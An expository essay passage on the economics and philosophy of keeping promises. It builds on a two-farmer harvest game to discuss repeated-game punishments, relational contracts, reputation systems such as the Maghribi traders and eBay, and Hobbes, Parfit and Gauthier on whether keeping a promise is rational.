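If the first farmer plays grim trigger, a single storm ends their cooperation for good. With δ = 0.9, the relationship is worth 20 to the second farmer when there are no storms and only about 10.5 when there are. If the first farmer instead stays at home for one season and then starts again, the relationship is worth about 18.3. The second farmer still does better by keeping his word, because breaking it once would leave him with about 17.9. When mistakes are possible, a short punishment can be much better than a permanent one.

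Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels, whose members promise to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so it can't tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price falls below it, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed time before restricting output again.

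In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. When the price falls, the firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they never responded to low prices, each firm could secretly produce more, and the others would blame weak demand. The first farmer is in the same position after a storm. He can be quite sure that his neighbour came, but if he never punished a ruined harvest, his neighbour would have no reason to come next time.

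Green and Porter show that a working cartel may need repeated price wars when breach is hard to see. Economists had often taken such wars as evidence that firms were trying to form a cartel and failing. A cartel doesn't need price wars when breach is easy to see. Makers of high-voltage switchgear, for example, used a "phases of the moon" system to decide whose turn it was to bid low for a contract, so any firm that bid low out of turn would have given itself away.

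### The temptation to forgive

After a real breach, the second farmer might suggest that they forget the matter, since both would then get 2 a season instead of the 0 they get by staying at home for ever. But if he expects his neighbour to agree, he has no reason to keep his promise in the first place.

Farrell and Maskin are sceptical of punishments that hurt both sides, because people who can talk are likely to call them off. They define an agreement as weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to continue in a way that both like less than another continuation under the same agreement. Grim trigger fails this test. A punishment of a single season at home also fails, because both men would rather skip it.

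A one-season penance can deter a breach without giving the injured farmer a reason to waive it. Suppose the second farmer breaks his promise. The next season he helps while the first stays at home, and then they return to helping each other. He gets −1 in the penance season instead of 2, so he loses 3 then for the 1 he gained from the breach. This deters him if 3δ is at least 1, so the threshold is 1/3, the same as for grim trigger, although the punishment lasts only one season. He is willing to do the penance because refusing only postpones it, and doing it is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which isn't negative if δ is at least 1/3. The first farmer prefers the penance to forgiveness because it gives him 3 that season instead of 2.

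Farrell and Maskin's example of a prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the harvest game, and every outcome that gives both players more than 0 can survive renegotiation if the players are patient enough. In their reply to a related article, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, they say their general theorem extends what Eric van Damme had reported for the prisoner's dilemma. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, later found a mistaken step in the theorem's proof and repaired it under slightly stricter conditions, but the arithmetic of the penance doesn't depend on that step.

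Renegotiation rules out more agreements in other games. Two firms that compete on price can share a monopoly's profits under a renegotiation-proof agreement only if each gets at least nearly a third of them. In a variant of stone, scissors, paper in which both players lose if they make the same choice, the only agreement that survives renegotiation is the equilibrium of the game played once.

Never helping also passes the weak test, because an agreement never to help contains nothing better for the farmers to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger test also compares an agreement with other weakly renegotiation-proof ones. It rules out never helping if δ is at least 1/3, since both farmers would prefer the agreement with a penance. In some games, however, no agreement passes the stronger test, and economists still disagree about how to model renegotiation.

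### How large a bonus can a firm promise?

Firms rely on the same incentives. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. These agreements can depend on things that no court could verify, such as whether a part was well made. They often fill gaps in formal contracts. General Motors and its main union had a 1,700-page contract and still settled important matters informally. Watson thinks that almost all contracts combine external enforcement with self-enforcement.

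Suppose a manufacturer needs one part a year. By taking extra care, which costs 45, the supplier has an even chance of making a part worth 100 more than usual. The manufacturer promises a bonus of 90 for a good part, so the expected bonus just covers the cost of care. On average the manufacturer gains 50 and pays 45, so the arrangement is worth 5 a year to it. When a good part arrives, the manufacturer can save 90 by refusing to pay, but the supplier will then never take extra care again. At an interest rate *r*, losing 5 a year for ever is equivalent to losing 5/*r* today. This loss is 100 at 5 per cent, which is more than the 90 saved, so the manufacturer pays. At 10 per cent the loss is only 50, so the manufacturer would refuse, and a supplier who foresees this takes no extra care.

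In general, a firm can credibly promise a bonus only up to the present value of what it would lose if the relationship broke down. The second farmer in the harvest game makes a similar comparison, weighing the 1 he saves today against the 2 he would lose each season. Baker and colleagues show that when either side might back out, the difference between the largest and smallest promised bonus can't exceed the present value of what both would lose together. In *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003), Jonathan Levin found that this limit often makes it best to pay the whole bonus if performance reaches a certain level and nothing otherwise.

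The manufacturer's temptation to refuse the bonus depends on who owns the part. If the manufacturer already owns it, as it would if the supplier were its employee, refusing saves the full 90. If the supplier is a separate firm that owns the part until it is sold, a manufacturer that refuses the bonus still has to buy the part. Suppose they would bargain to an even split of the gain, so that a good part costs 50 more than an ordinary one. Refusing the bonus then saves only 40.

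| Interest rate | Present value of the relationship to the manufacturer | If the manufacturer owns the part (breach saves 90) | If the supplier owns the part (breach saves 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | Pays | Pays |
| 10% | 50 | Refuses | Pays |
| 15% | 33 | Refuses | Refuses |

The supplier's independence makes the promise easier to keep here, but it can also make it harder. If the part's price elsewhere varies widely, one firm or the other will often be tempted to abandon the agreed price and bargain for a better one. According to Baker and colleagues, this is a reason for a firm to bring such work in-house.

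A better alternative can also make a good agreement unworkable. Suppose the manufacturer could get 2 a year, instead of nothing, from ordinary dealings after a breach. The relationship would then be worth only 3 a year more than the alternative. At 5 per cent, that has a present value of 60, so the manufacturer would no longer pay the bonus of 90, and both firms would have to accept the less valuable arrangement.

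The supplier may not know how good the manufacturer's alternatives are. In the model of *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), an employer who knows her own alternatives and sets the terms has a reason to make those alternatives sound worse than they are. The worker then thinks the employer needs the relationship, so the worker believes her promise of a large bonus and works hard for it, but she doesn't pay.

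## Can reputation keep promises between strangers?

A neighbour can punish a man for breaking a promise by no longer helping him. If the victim will never meet the man again, other people have to refuse to deal with him instead, which they can do only if they learn what he did. An employer who cheats one worker of a bonus, for example, may lose very little if the next worker never hears about it.

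Suppose the second farmer rents land in a different valley every year. Each season he meets a new first farmer, who has to help before he does, and he promises to return the help. The two never meet again. As before, another season follows with probability δ.

### How far the news has to travel

If the second farmer always keeps his word, he gets 2 a season, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. Suppose that if he breaks it, each later partner hears about it with probability *s* and then refuses to help him. Partners who don't hear about it still help him.

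After one breach he has no reason to be honest with anybody, as long as further breaches don't spread the news any further. He therefore cheats everyone who still helps him. He gets 3 this season, and in each later season he gets 3 with probability 1 − *s* and nothing with probability *s*. Breach is then worth

3 + 3(1 − *s*)(δ + δ² + …) = 3 + 3(1 − *s*)δ/(1 − δ).

He keeps his promise if 2/(1 − δ) is at least as much. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

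2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + 3(1 − *s*)δ = 3 − 3*s*δ,

so *s*δ must be at least 1/3.

If everyone hears of a breach, *s* is 1 and the condition is the same as for two neighbours. With δ = 0.8, keeping a promise is worth at least as much as cheating only if *s* is at least about 0.42. At *s* = 0.4, cheating is worth 10.2 and keeping the promise is worth 10.

| Continuation probability (δ) | Chance that a later partner must have of hearing about a breach (*s*) |
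|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 |

If *s* is a third or less, no amount of patience is enough.

The speed of the news also matters. Suppose everyone learns at once that the farmer cheats, but only after he has done it for *n* seasons. The promise holds if δ to the power *n* is at least 1/3. With δ = 0.8, news that arrives after four seasons still deters him, but news that arrives after five narrowly fails to.

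Before he helps, the next partner has to recognise the man in front of him as the man in the story. He has to be able to tell from the story whether the farmer stayed at home or a storm ruined his work. He also needs reason to believe the story, because a rival can invent a breach as easily as a victim can report one.

### Why would a stranger join in?

A partner who only hears of the breach didn't suffer from it. If he expected the man to keep his word this time, he would get 2 by helping and 0 by refusing, so refusing would mean giving up 2 to punish a wrong done to somebody else.

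*The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012), a study of medieval merchants and their overseas agents, explains why refusing to deal with a known cheat can be in a partner's own interest. An agent with a bad name has less to lose by cheating again, so he will cheat where an agent with a good name would not. Similarly, in the harvest game, once people know of the second farmer's breach, he has no good name to protect. He may be no greedier than anyone else, but others no longer have reason to believe his promises, and anyone who helps him can expect −1.

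Whether employers avoid someone who cheated another employer depends on how they expect others to treat him. If they expect only the victim and his friends to react, a cheat has as much to lose by cheating a new employer as an honest man does, so the new employer has no reason to avoid him. Greif calls this expectation individualist and the expectation that all employers will shun a cheat collectivist, and either can sustain itself.

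Refusing to help a cheat may still damage a farmer's own reputation. Suppose the farmers take turns going first, and the only record lists who helped and who didn't. A farmer who refuses to help a known cheat then gets the same mark as the cheat. This is a first-order record, which shows only what each person did. A higher-order record also reflects the other person's standing, so refusing a cheat doesn't harm the refuser's reputation. It is much harder to keep, because judging a refusal requires knowing whether the other person deserved it, and that may depend on whom that person had refused before.

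Strangers can get most of the information they need about each other from a simple label. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) proved a folk theorem for people who change partners but carry a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, that changes by fixed rules. With such labels, a community can reach any outcome that benefits everyone. In the harvest game, for instance, a cheat might carry a mark until he has spent one season helping a partner who does nothing in return, the same penance that can deter a neighbour. The partner gains from this and needs to see only the mark to know what to do.

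### Punishment without names

Kandori also showed that people can sometimes cooperate when they know nothing beyond their own experience. Each person cooperates until someone cheats them, and then cheats everyone they meet. Their victims do the same, so a single breach spreads through the community and eventually reaches the person who started it.

Suppose four farmers pair off at random each season, choose at the same time whether to help, and can't recognise one another. One of them cheats and gets 3. From then on, he and his victim both withhold help. The next season, they have a two-in-three chance of meeting the two honest farmers, after which nobody helps anybody. Otherwise they meet each other, and the two honest farmers help each other for another season. With δ = 0.8, cheating is worth about 5.2 in total and helping is worth 10. The scheme deters cheating if δ is at least about 0.54,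 compared with 1/3 for two farmers who always meet each other.

The victim might prefer to absorb his loss quietly, since cheating others would hasten the collapse of cooperation. With four farmers he never gains by holding back, because the first cheat is spreading the trouble anyway. In a large community he has more cooperation to protect. Even so, Ellison (1994) proved in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* that contagious punishment can support cooperation without extraordinary patience, and that it can survive a few mistakes with little loss.

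However, contagion takes time. In a village of a hundred, the number of people withholding help can at most double each season, so it takes at least seven seasons to reach everyone. Contagion also ruins people who did nothing wrong, and a few villagers who always cheat can set it off at the start. *Sustaining Cooperation*, by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, associates contagion with large groups, in which people know little about each other's past, and exclusion with small groups that can watch their members. Merchants who can identify the man who cheated them can exclude him, which does less harm than cheating everyone else.

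### A reputation for being the reliable sort

A reputation can also be a belief about someone's character. Kreps and his colleagues showed that a slight doubt about whether a player is selfish can sustain cooperation in a game with a known end. In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine applied the idea to one long-lived player who meets a succession of people, each of whom deals with him once but knows how he treated those before.

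Suppose a baker promises good bread but could save money by using cheap flour. Customers buy only if they think today's bread has at least a one-in-three chance of being good. They think there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that he would never use cheap flour. Every evening the whole town learns what the bread was like, even if hardly anyone bought it.

Suppose the baker uses good flour every day. If customers stay away one morning, they must have put the chance of good bread below one third. By Bayes' rule, learning that it was good at least triples their estimate of the chance that he is incorruptible. Four such days raise it from 1 per cent to at least 81 per cent, so he can have at most four, however long he trades. Losing four days' custom matters little to a patient baker, so in every equilibrium he does almost as well as if he could bind himself to use good flour, whereas the folk theorem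 shows only that such an outcome is possible.

The second farmer can't prove himself this way. If nobody trusts him enough to help him first, he never gets the chance to return the help. He may have to offer something, perhaps a deposit, to get that chance.

The baker's reputation also becomes less secure if customers can't tell exactly what he did. Suppose good flour produces a bad batch one day in ten, while an ordinary baker's bread is bad half the time. If customers are 99 per cent sure that he is incorruptible, one bad batch lowers their estimate only to 95 per cent. If they are 50 per cent sure, it falls to 17 per cent. So using cheap flour is least risky for him when his reputation is at its best.

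If he gives in now and then, bad batches become more frequent than one in ten, and customers eventually notice. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves that under imperfect monitoring no player can permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that wouldn't be an equilibrium if everyone knew his type. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same authors, extends the result to cases in which the player can't see what others think of him. A reputation may still benefit him for many years before it fades. The theorem also doesn't apply to a farmer who keeps his word because others would shun him for breaking it, since he has that reason even if everyone knows he is selfish.

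### The man with a new name

All this assumes that a cheat keeps his name. If he can easily discard it, his next partner sees a stranger with no record, and *s* falls to zero. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem with the internet in mind and concluded that newcomers must "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from people with established names.

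In the harvest game, a newcomer could spend his first season giving help and receiving none. This same penance deters a farmer from breaking his word and changing his name if δ is at least 1/3. But every newcomer has to serve it, even honest ones, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than the one with dues, although it would be kinder to trust newcomers until they do something wrong. Their proof assumes a large population in which people have finite lives, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. An entry fee is an alternative that lets others trust a newcomer from his first day. With δ = 0.8, a fee of 1.25 deters a farmer from cheating and starting again, but it also keeps out honest people who would gain less than 1.25 by joining. Friedman and Resnick also consider giving each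 person one free name that he can't replace.

### The Maghribi traders

The most disputed historical case is the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants of North African origin who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could lie about the price or keep the goods. Their letters survive because people deposited them in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

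Greif's *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) argues that Maghribi traders formed a "coalition" in which an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of the rest. In one of its examples, merchants who had no part in the quarrel broke off dealings with Abun ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Abun complained that nobody had ever suffered such repudiation. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, he later cleared his name but still had little success finding partners.

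Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, reject this account. They argue that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with agents, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed. They accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce contracts informally.

Part of the dispute is about translation. Edwards and Ogilvie say that somebody accused Abun in a court of law, but Greif replies that the word in the letter, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather. They also disagree about Yahya ben Musa, an agent in Tunisia. A merchant in Fustat appealed to a court several times because Yahya hadn't sent him the proceeds of a sale. Yahya wrote that people had turned hostile and that his debtors were withholding payment. Edwards and Ogilvie think the case shows that courts could enforce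 such agreements, and they say the money withheld from Yahya was owed to his father's estate. Greif points out that the merchant's earlier appeals had failed and that the merchant then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. On Greif's reading, the court could publicise a complaint but couldn't make a distant agent pay.

In the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, Greif counts only four disputes with agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. He had complained in an earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), that many of their legal examples had nothing to do with trade. But a small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that courts were unimportant. An agent who expects to lose in court may pay before anyone sues, just as an agent who fears for his reputation may never give people a reason to shun him.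 The surviving papers are also a poor sample, since only 26 of the 818 documents in the main collection come from courts. Edwards and Ogilvie now argue that nobody can use such records to measure how much the law mattered.

Greif's comparison with Genoa is more helpful. About 15 per cent of the Maghribi letters' content discusses how other traders behaved, while a historian who read thousands of letters in one Genoese archive found none that told outsiders the details of a deal. Only about 2 per cent of the Maghribi agents in Greif's sample were Muslims, although the traders often dealt with Muslims in other ways. In Genoa, people from elsewhere sent or carried at least 18 per cent of the total that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. These figures suggest that the Maghribis paid close attention to one another's conduct and preferred agents whose names they knew. They don't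 show whether an agent feared gossip more than a judge, and the Genoese letters date from the sixteenth century.

At least in Greif's account, each merchant decided for himself whether to shun a known cheat, and nobody punished those who hired one. Merchants didn't need to hear of every breach, as long as they could ask about an agent before hiring him. But Greif agrees that courts registered agreements, settled some debts and made misconduct public, so even on his account the traders didn't rely on reputation alone.

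### The diamond dealers' club

The New York Diamond Dealers Club is much more organised and has its own arbitration panels. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes a trade in which a handshake and the words *mazel u'broche* make a deal binding. Buyers often need thirty or sixty days to pay, because they have to cut and sell the stones first and few can borrow easily from a bank. Sellers therefore hand over valuable stones in return for a promise to pay later.

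The diamond dealers' club had about 2,000 members, who agreed to take their disputes with each other to its arbitrators instead of the courts. Members brought around 150 cases a year and settled most of them before judgment. If the loser didn't pay within ten working days, the club posted his picture in its rooms and informed the other diamond exchanges in a world federation of twenty. It could also suspend or expel him. A rabbinical court could ban an Orthodox dealer from the Jewish community, and a New York court could confirm the award, though winners rarely needed to ask.

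The club keeps the outcome of an arbitration secret as long as the loser pays promptly. This gives him a strong reason to pay, because paying protects his reputation. Expulsion is less useful, since a dealer who has already lost his membership may feel free to fight the club in court. Bernstein finds that the arbitrators suspend members more often than they expel them.

According to Bernstein, reputation is the only means of enforcement among dealers who belong to no exchange, and the main reason exchange members obey the arbitrators. The club once expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the trade in the press but really because it disliked the price list he published. Other dealers still valued his list, so the club couldn't drive him out of the business. It readmitted him after he challenged his expulsion in court, and he later became one of its arbitrators. The club's power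 to exclude a member therefore depends on whether other dealers want to avoid him.

Still, the club is an external enforcer backed by the law. The arrangement has also weakened since Bernstein described it. Richman reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that diamond merchants trust one another less and have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration.

### Postcards on eBay

A buyer on the auction site eBay usually pays before the seller sends the goods, so he is in the first farmer's position. After a sale, the buyer and seller can rate each other, and the site shows the seller's score to later buyers. Established sellers tend to get better prices, but they may also write better descriptions or sell better goods. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes an experiment to separate the effect of reputation from these other differences.

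One of the researchers, John Swanson, was a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and prepared 200 pairs of similar lots of old postcards. A random device determined which lot in each pair he would sell under his own name and which under a new one. He gave every buyer the same service. In the 198 usable pairs, he sold 63 per cent of the lots under his own name and 56 per cent under the new ones. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more to the established seller. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 4 per cent of the time.

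Some of that premium may have come from past customers who knew Swanson's service first-hand. People who had rated him before the experiment made up 24 per cent of the bidders on his own lots and 11 per cent on the new sellers' lots, counting each bidder once per lot. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of his public score from the effect of past customers' own opinions of him.

At the median price of $14.99, the premium came to $1.23 a lot. A seller who took one buyer's money and kept the cards might gain nearly the whole price, so he would be worse off only if he lost the premium on about a dozen later sales. The prospect of that loss would deter a dealer who sells dozens of lots a week, but only if one breach ruined his reputation, and one more complaint would hardly have changed a score above 2,000.

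Resnick and colleagues also tested how complaints affect a seller with a short record. They gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings each and offered another 35 matched pairs of lots. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, and buyers were not measurably less willing to pay the sellers with complaints. This suggests that a new seller could cheat once or twice with little penalty, though the sample was small and the complaints were vague and came from accounts with no history.

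Buyers did almost all the punishing on eBay, each by bidding less or shopping elsewhere. The company organised the record of ratings but, apart from pursuing fraud, did not penalise sellers for bad scores. The record depended on good will, because a buyer gains nothing by rating a seller he won't use again. About half of buyers left a rating anyway. The researchers suspect that few people looked beyond the total score, which barely changed after one complaint. In 2003 eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings beside the total. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, whose work Resnick and colleagues cite, found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after that change.

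## Is it rational to keep a promise after the other side has performed?

Every penalty discussed so far, from a neighbour's refusal to a bad rating, works only if somebody can impose it later. Suppose the second farmer has sold his land and will sail for another country tomorrow night. His neighbour has spent today harvesting the second farmer's corn, nobody else knows of the promise, and the two men will never hear of each other again. The second farmer gets 2 if he helps in his neighbour's field tomorrow and 3 if he spends the day packing. Leaving aside any moral duty, does he have a reason to help?

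### Hobbes and the Foole

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, "Of Other Laws of Nature", Hobbes gives the case for breaking promises to a character he calls the Foole. The Foole accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them, but he doubts that breaking them is always unreasonable. He argues that because each man has to look after his own survival and contentment, it is reasonable to keep covenants when that benefits him and break them when it doesn't. The Foole is thinking especially of a man who wins a kingdom by treachery and then has nobody left to fear.

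Hobbes considers only promises that some power can enforce, or cases in which "one of the parties has performed already", as the first farmer has. He has already called void the promises that neither side has performed and nobody can enforce. He gives two reasons to keep the promises that remain. First, if a man does something that he should expect to destroy him, a lucky escape doesn't make it reasonable. Second, nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive people who help him, so others will accept him as an ally only by mistake, and he can't sensibly count on their mistakes.

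Commentators disagree about what kind of argument this is. It may be only a calculation of risk. The second farmer gains 1 by breaking his word, so if discovery would lose him allies worth 1,000, he does worse on average by breaking it whenever the chance of discovery is above one in a thousand. That is a good answer to someone who must go on living among the people he cheats, but the emigrant runs no such risk. The philosopher Gregory Kavka took Hobbes to be defending a general rule. People do better to keep all their covenants than to look for exceptions, because they misjudge when they are safe and one misjudgement can be fatal. The emigrant can agree with that and still be sure that he is safe today. *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* criticises both Kavka's reconstruction and Jean Hampton's, but agrees with Hobbes that keeping covenants is rational.

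Hobbes may instead be attacking people who make their principles known. He says that the Foole speaks in his heart and "sometimes also with his tongue", and a man who announces that he cheats when it benefits him will have trouble finding allies. This argument would not apply to a Foole who keeps quiet and cheats unseen.

Lovett, in *Hobbes's reply to the fool and the prudence of self-binding*, thinks the reply makes sense as an incompletely worked-out claim that it is prudent to bind oneself. The philosopher David Gauthier similarly thinks the Foole's mistake is his disposition to decide each case by what benefits him, because people who know of it won't make agreements with him. On this view, before his neighbour helped with the harvest, the second farmer should have considered which disposition would benefit him.

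### A desert and a toxin

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) uses a story to show how much a disposition to keep promises can benefit the person who has it. A man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he stops the only other driver in the area. He has no money with him, so he promises her a large reward if she takes him home. But he never does anything that he expects to be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. When he lies, a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there.

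Philosophers call this case Parfit's hitchhiker. It has the same structure as the harvest game, except that the promisee can tell in advance what the promisor will do. The hitchhiker is left in the desert because he always takes the best option at each moment, and the driver can tell that he won't pay once he is home. If he were the kind of person who pays, he would be at home and somewhat poorer.

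Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) suggests that he may be unable to simply decide to pay. In the puzzle, a billionaire shows you a toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A machine will read your intention, and if you pass, you will have the money by morning and can keep it whether or not you drink. You may not arrange an outside incentive, such as a bet that you would lose by not drinking.

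Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But you know at midnight that by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can only make you ill. Kavka concludes that you can't intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do, however much you would gain by intending it. If he is right, a second farmer who cares only about corn and has thought about tomorrow can't sincerely intend to help, so his promise is a lie when he makes it, even if no one doubts him.

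### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person can choose how he will make his later choices. A straightforward maximiser always takes whatever gives him most at the time. A constrained maximiser does his part in an arrangement that is nearly fair and benefits everyone, provided he expects the others to do theirs. With anybody else, he behaves like a straightforward maximiser, which makes him hard to exploit. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, stresses that a constrained maximiser isn't building up trust in order to profit from it later; he would keep his word even if he expected no further dealings with the other side.

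According to Uzan-Milofsky, an early version of the theory tacitly assumed that people could see each other's dispositions clearly, and Gauthier changed it after Parfit pointed this out. *Morals by Agreement* assumes only that people are "translucent", which means that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. (Programs that show each other their code could do better.)

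Whether the constrained disposition is advantageous then depends on three numbers. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and so cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one wrongly trusts him and gets cheated.

Gauthier measures payoffs on a scale where someone who cooperates and gets nothing back receives 0, and the person who cheats him receives 1. We can put the simultaneous harvest game on this scale by adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 4. Mutual help is then worth 3/4 and mutual refusal 1/4.

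Everyone starts from the 1/4 that he gets when nobody helps. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/2 when he meets one of his own kind and they recognise each other, which has probability *rp*. He loses the 1/4 when a straightforward maximiser takes him in, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. He can therefore expect

1/4 + *rp*/2 − (1 − *r*)*q*/4.

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 3/4 whenever he meets a constrained one and deceives him, so he can expect

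1/4 + 3*rq*/4.

The first is larger if 2*rp* is greater than (1 + 2*r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/(2*r*).

If half the population is constrained, *p*/*q* has to exceed 2 for constrained maximisers to have the higher expected payoff. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.3, for example, a constrained maximiser can expect 0.41 and a straightforward one 0.36. If *q* rises to 0.5, the constrained maximiser can expect 0.39 and the straightforward one 0.44, so the Foole is right that it is rational to break the promise.

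| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.67 |
| Almost 1 | 1.5 |

If nobody could tell constrained maximisers from cheats, a constrained maximiser would trust cheats as readily as other constrained maximisers, so *p*/*q* couldn't be above 1 and the disposition would never pay. If cheats never deceived anybody, the disposition would always pay, as long as constrained maximisers sometimes met and recognised each other. Between these extremes, whether it pays depends largely on how common it is. If *p*/*q* is 3, the disposition pays when more than a quarter of the population already has it and loses when fewer do, so a community of Fooles and a community of honest people can both last.

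Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument may apply only to a single rational person entering a population of simple rule-followers. Gauthier's chooser takes everyone else's disposition as given. If everyone is choosing at once, each person needs to know *r*, the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population, before choosing, but *r* depends on what they all choose.

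Franssen also refines the model to include accidents between constrained maximisers, in which only one trusts the other. In the harvest game, these accidents do no harm on average. A farmer in an accident is as likely to gain 3 as to lose 1, and the average of 1 is better than the 0 each farmer gets when neither trusts the other.

The emigrant's case is simpler because only the promisor's character has to be judged. Suppose the first farmer trusts a reliable promisor 80 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 40 per cent of the time. The reliable promisor's expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the unreliable promisor's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. In general, the second farmer does better by being reliable if people trust reliable promisors more than one and a half times as often as unreliable ones.

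*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) offers a different explanation of cooperation, in which players believe that others may detect a change of plan. Suppose both farmers plan to help at the same time, and one considers staying at home. If there is a chance of at least one third that his neighbour will notice and stay at home too, he can expect to lose at least as much as he saves. The risk of being noticed can't hold the emigrant to his promise, because his neighbour has already done the work by the time he decides whether to keep it, so his character would have to be visible before the neighbour helps.

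### Fair terms and large groups

Constrained maximisers refuse to cooperate with people they expect to cheat. Uzan-Milofsky asks how they can do so when an agreement has many parties. Suppose all the runners in a race agree not to take steroids, and one of them suspects that a rival will cheat. He can't stay clean against the honest runners while taking steroids against the suspected cheat, because they are all in the same race. A single suspicion may therefore undo the whole agreement. If the honest runners need officials to keep cheats out, the agreement depends on external enforcement.

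The argument also does not settle the terms of the promise. The second farmer could honestly offer only a half chance of help, as in Schelling's coin toss. This offer would be worth 0.5 to his neighbour and 2.5 to himself. A neighbour who is what Gauthier calls "broadly compliant" would accept it, because he takes any deal that is better for him than no deal, while a "narrowly compliant" one would hold out for a fair share. Gauthier argues that narrow compliance is rational, because people who accept bad terms invite worse offers.

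Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, accepts that Gauthier's argument may show that trustworthiness pays, but finds a gap in the argument for fairness, which Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had pointed out. Someone who accepts unfair terms gives up no deals, and still benefits when other people's refusals discourage greedy offers. In one of Koons's games, two people would get 2 each if both held out for fair terms, but each does better by giving in, so they end up with 1 each. He proposes that people refuse to deal with anyone who would accept unfair terms, or who would deal with people who accept them, and so on without end. Holding out is then stable once enough people do it, but the rule is demanding for people who can only partly tell how others would act.

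### Can a rational man do something irrational?

Parfit thinks that even if it pays to be reliable, this does not make it rational for the second farmer, who is emigrating, to spend tomorrow working in his neighbour's field. He imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while, and since threats now have no effect on him, the robber has no reason to carry them out. It was rational to take the drug, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, the farmer may have been wise to become someone who keeps his word, even if it is foolish for him to keep it now.

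Gauthier replies that we should judge dispositions first. On his view, a disposition is rational if no other would serve its owner better, and a choice is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, answers that this doesn't make it rational for the person who moves second to keep his promise. The second farmer adopted the disposition because it would get him help, and once he has been helped, the same reasoning favors dropping it.

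The farmer might have made the disposition permanent, and his neighbour would trust only a permanent one. MacIntosh compares this to a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis. It would get the farmer to the field, and it would be rational for him to acquire it. But MacIntosh doesn't think acting on it would be rational or even voluntary, because the farmer would be going against what he wants most at that moment.

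Alternatively, he might have come to care about keeping his word to people who keep theirs to him. If he values that at 1.5, helping is worth 3.5 to him and packing only 3, so he helps willingly. MacIntosh prefers this account, though accepting it means giving up Gauthier's idea that a rational person refrains from doing what would satisfy him most. It also changes the game, since a farmer with these preferences was never in the position we gave the emigrant.

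### Sticking to a plan

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, connects Gauthier's conclusion with his own idea of resolute choice. Game theorists usually assume that a sensible person rejects any plan he expects to abandon, which leaves the second farmer with 0. A resolute person compares whole plans, sees that exchanging help gives him 2, and does his part because he has settled on that plan. He can do this without hypnosis or any change in his preferences about the outcome. McClennen doubts that a way of choosing can be the only rational one if it regularly leaves people worse off by their own standards.

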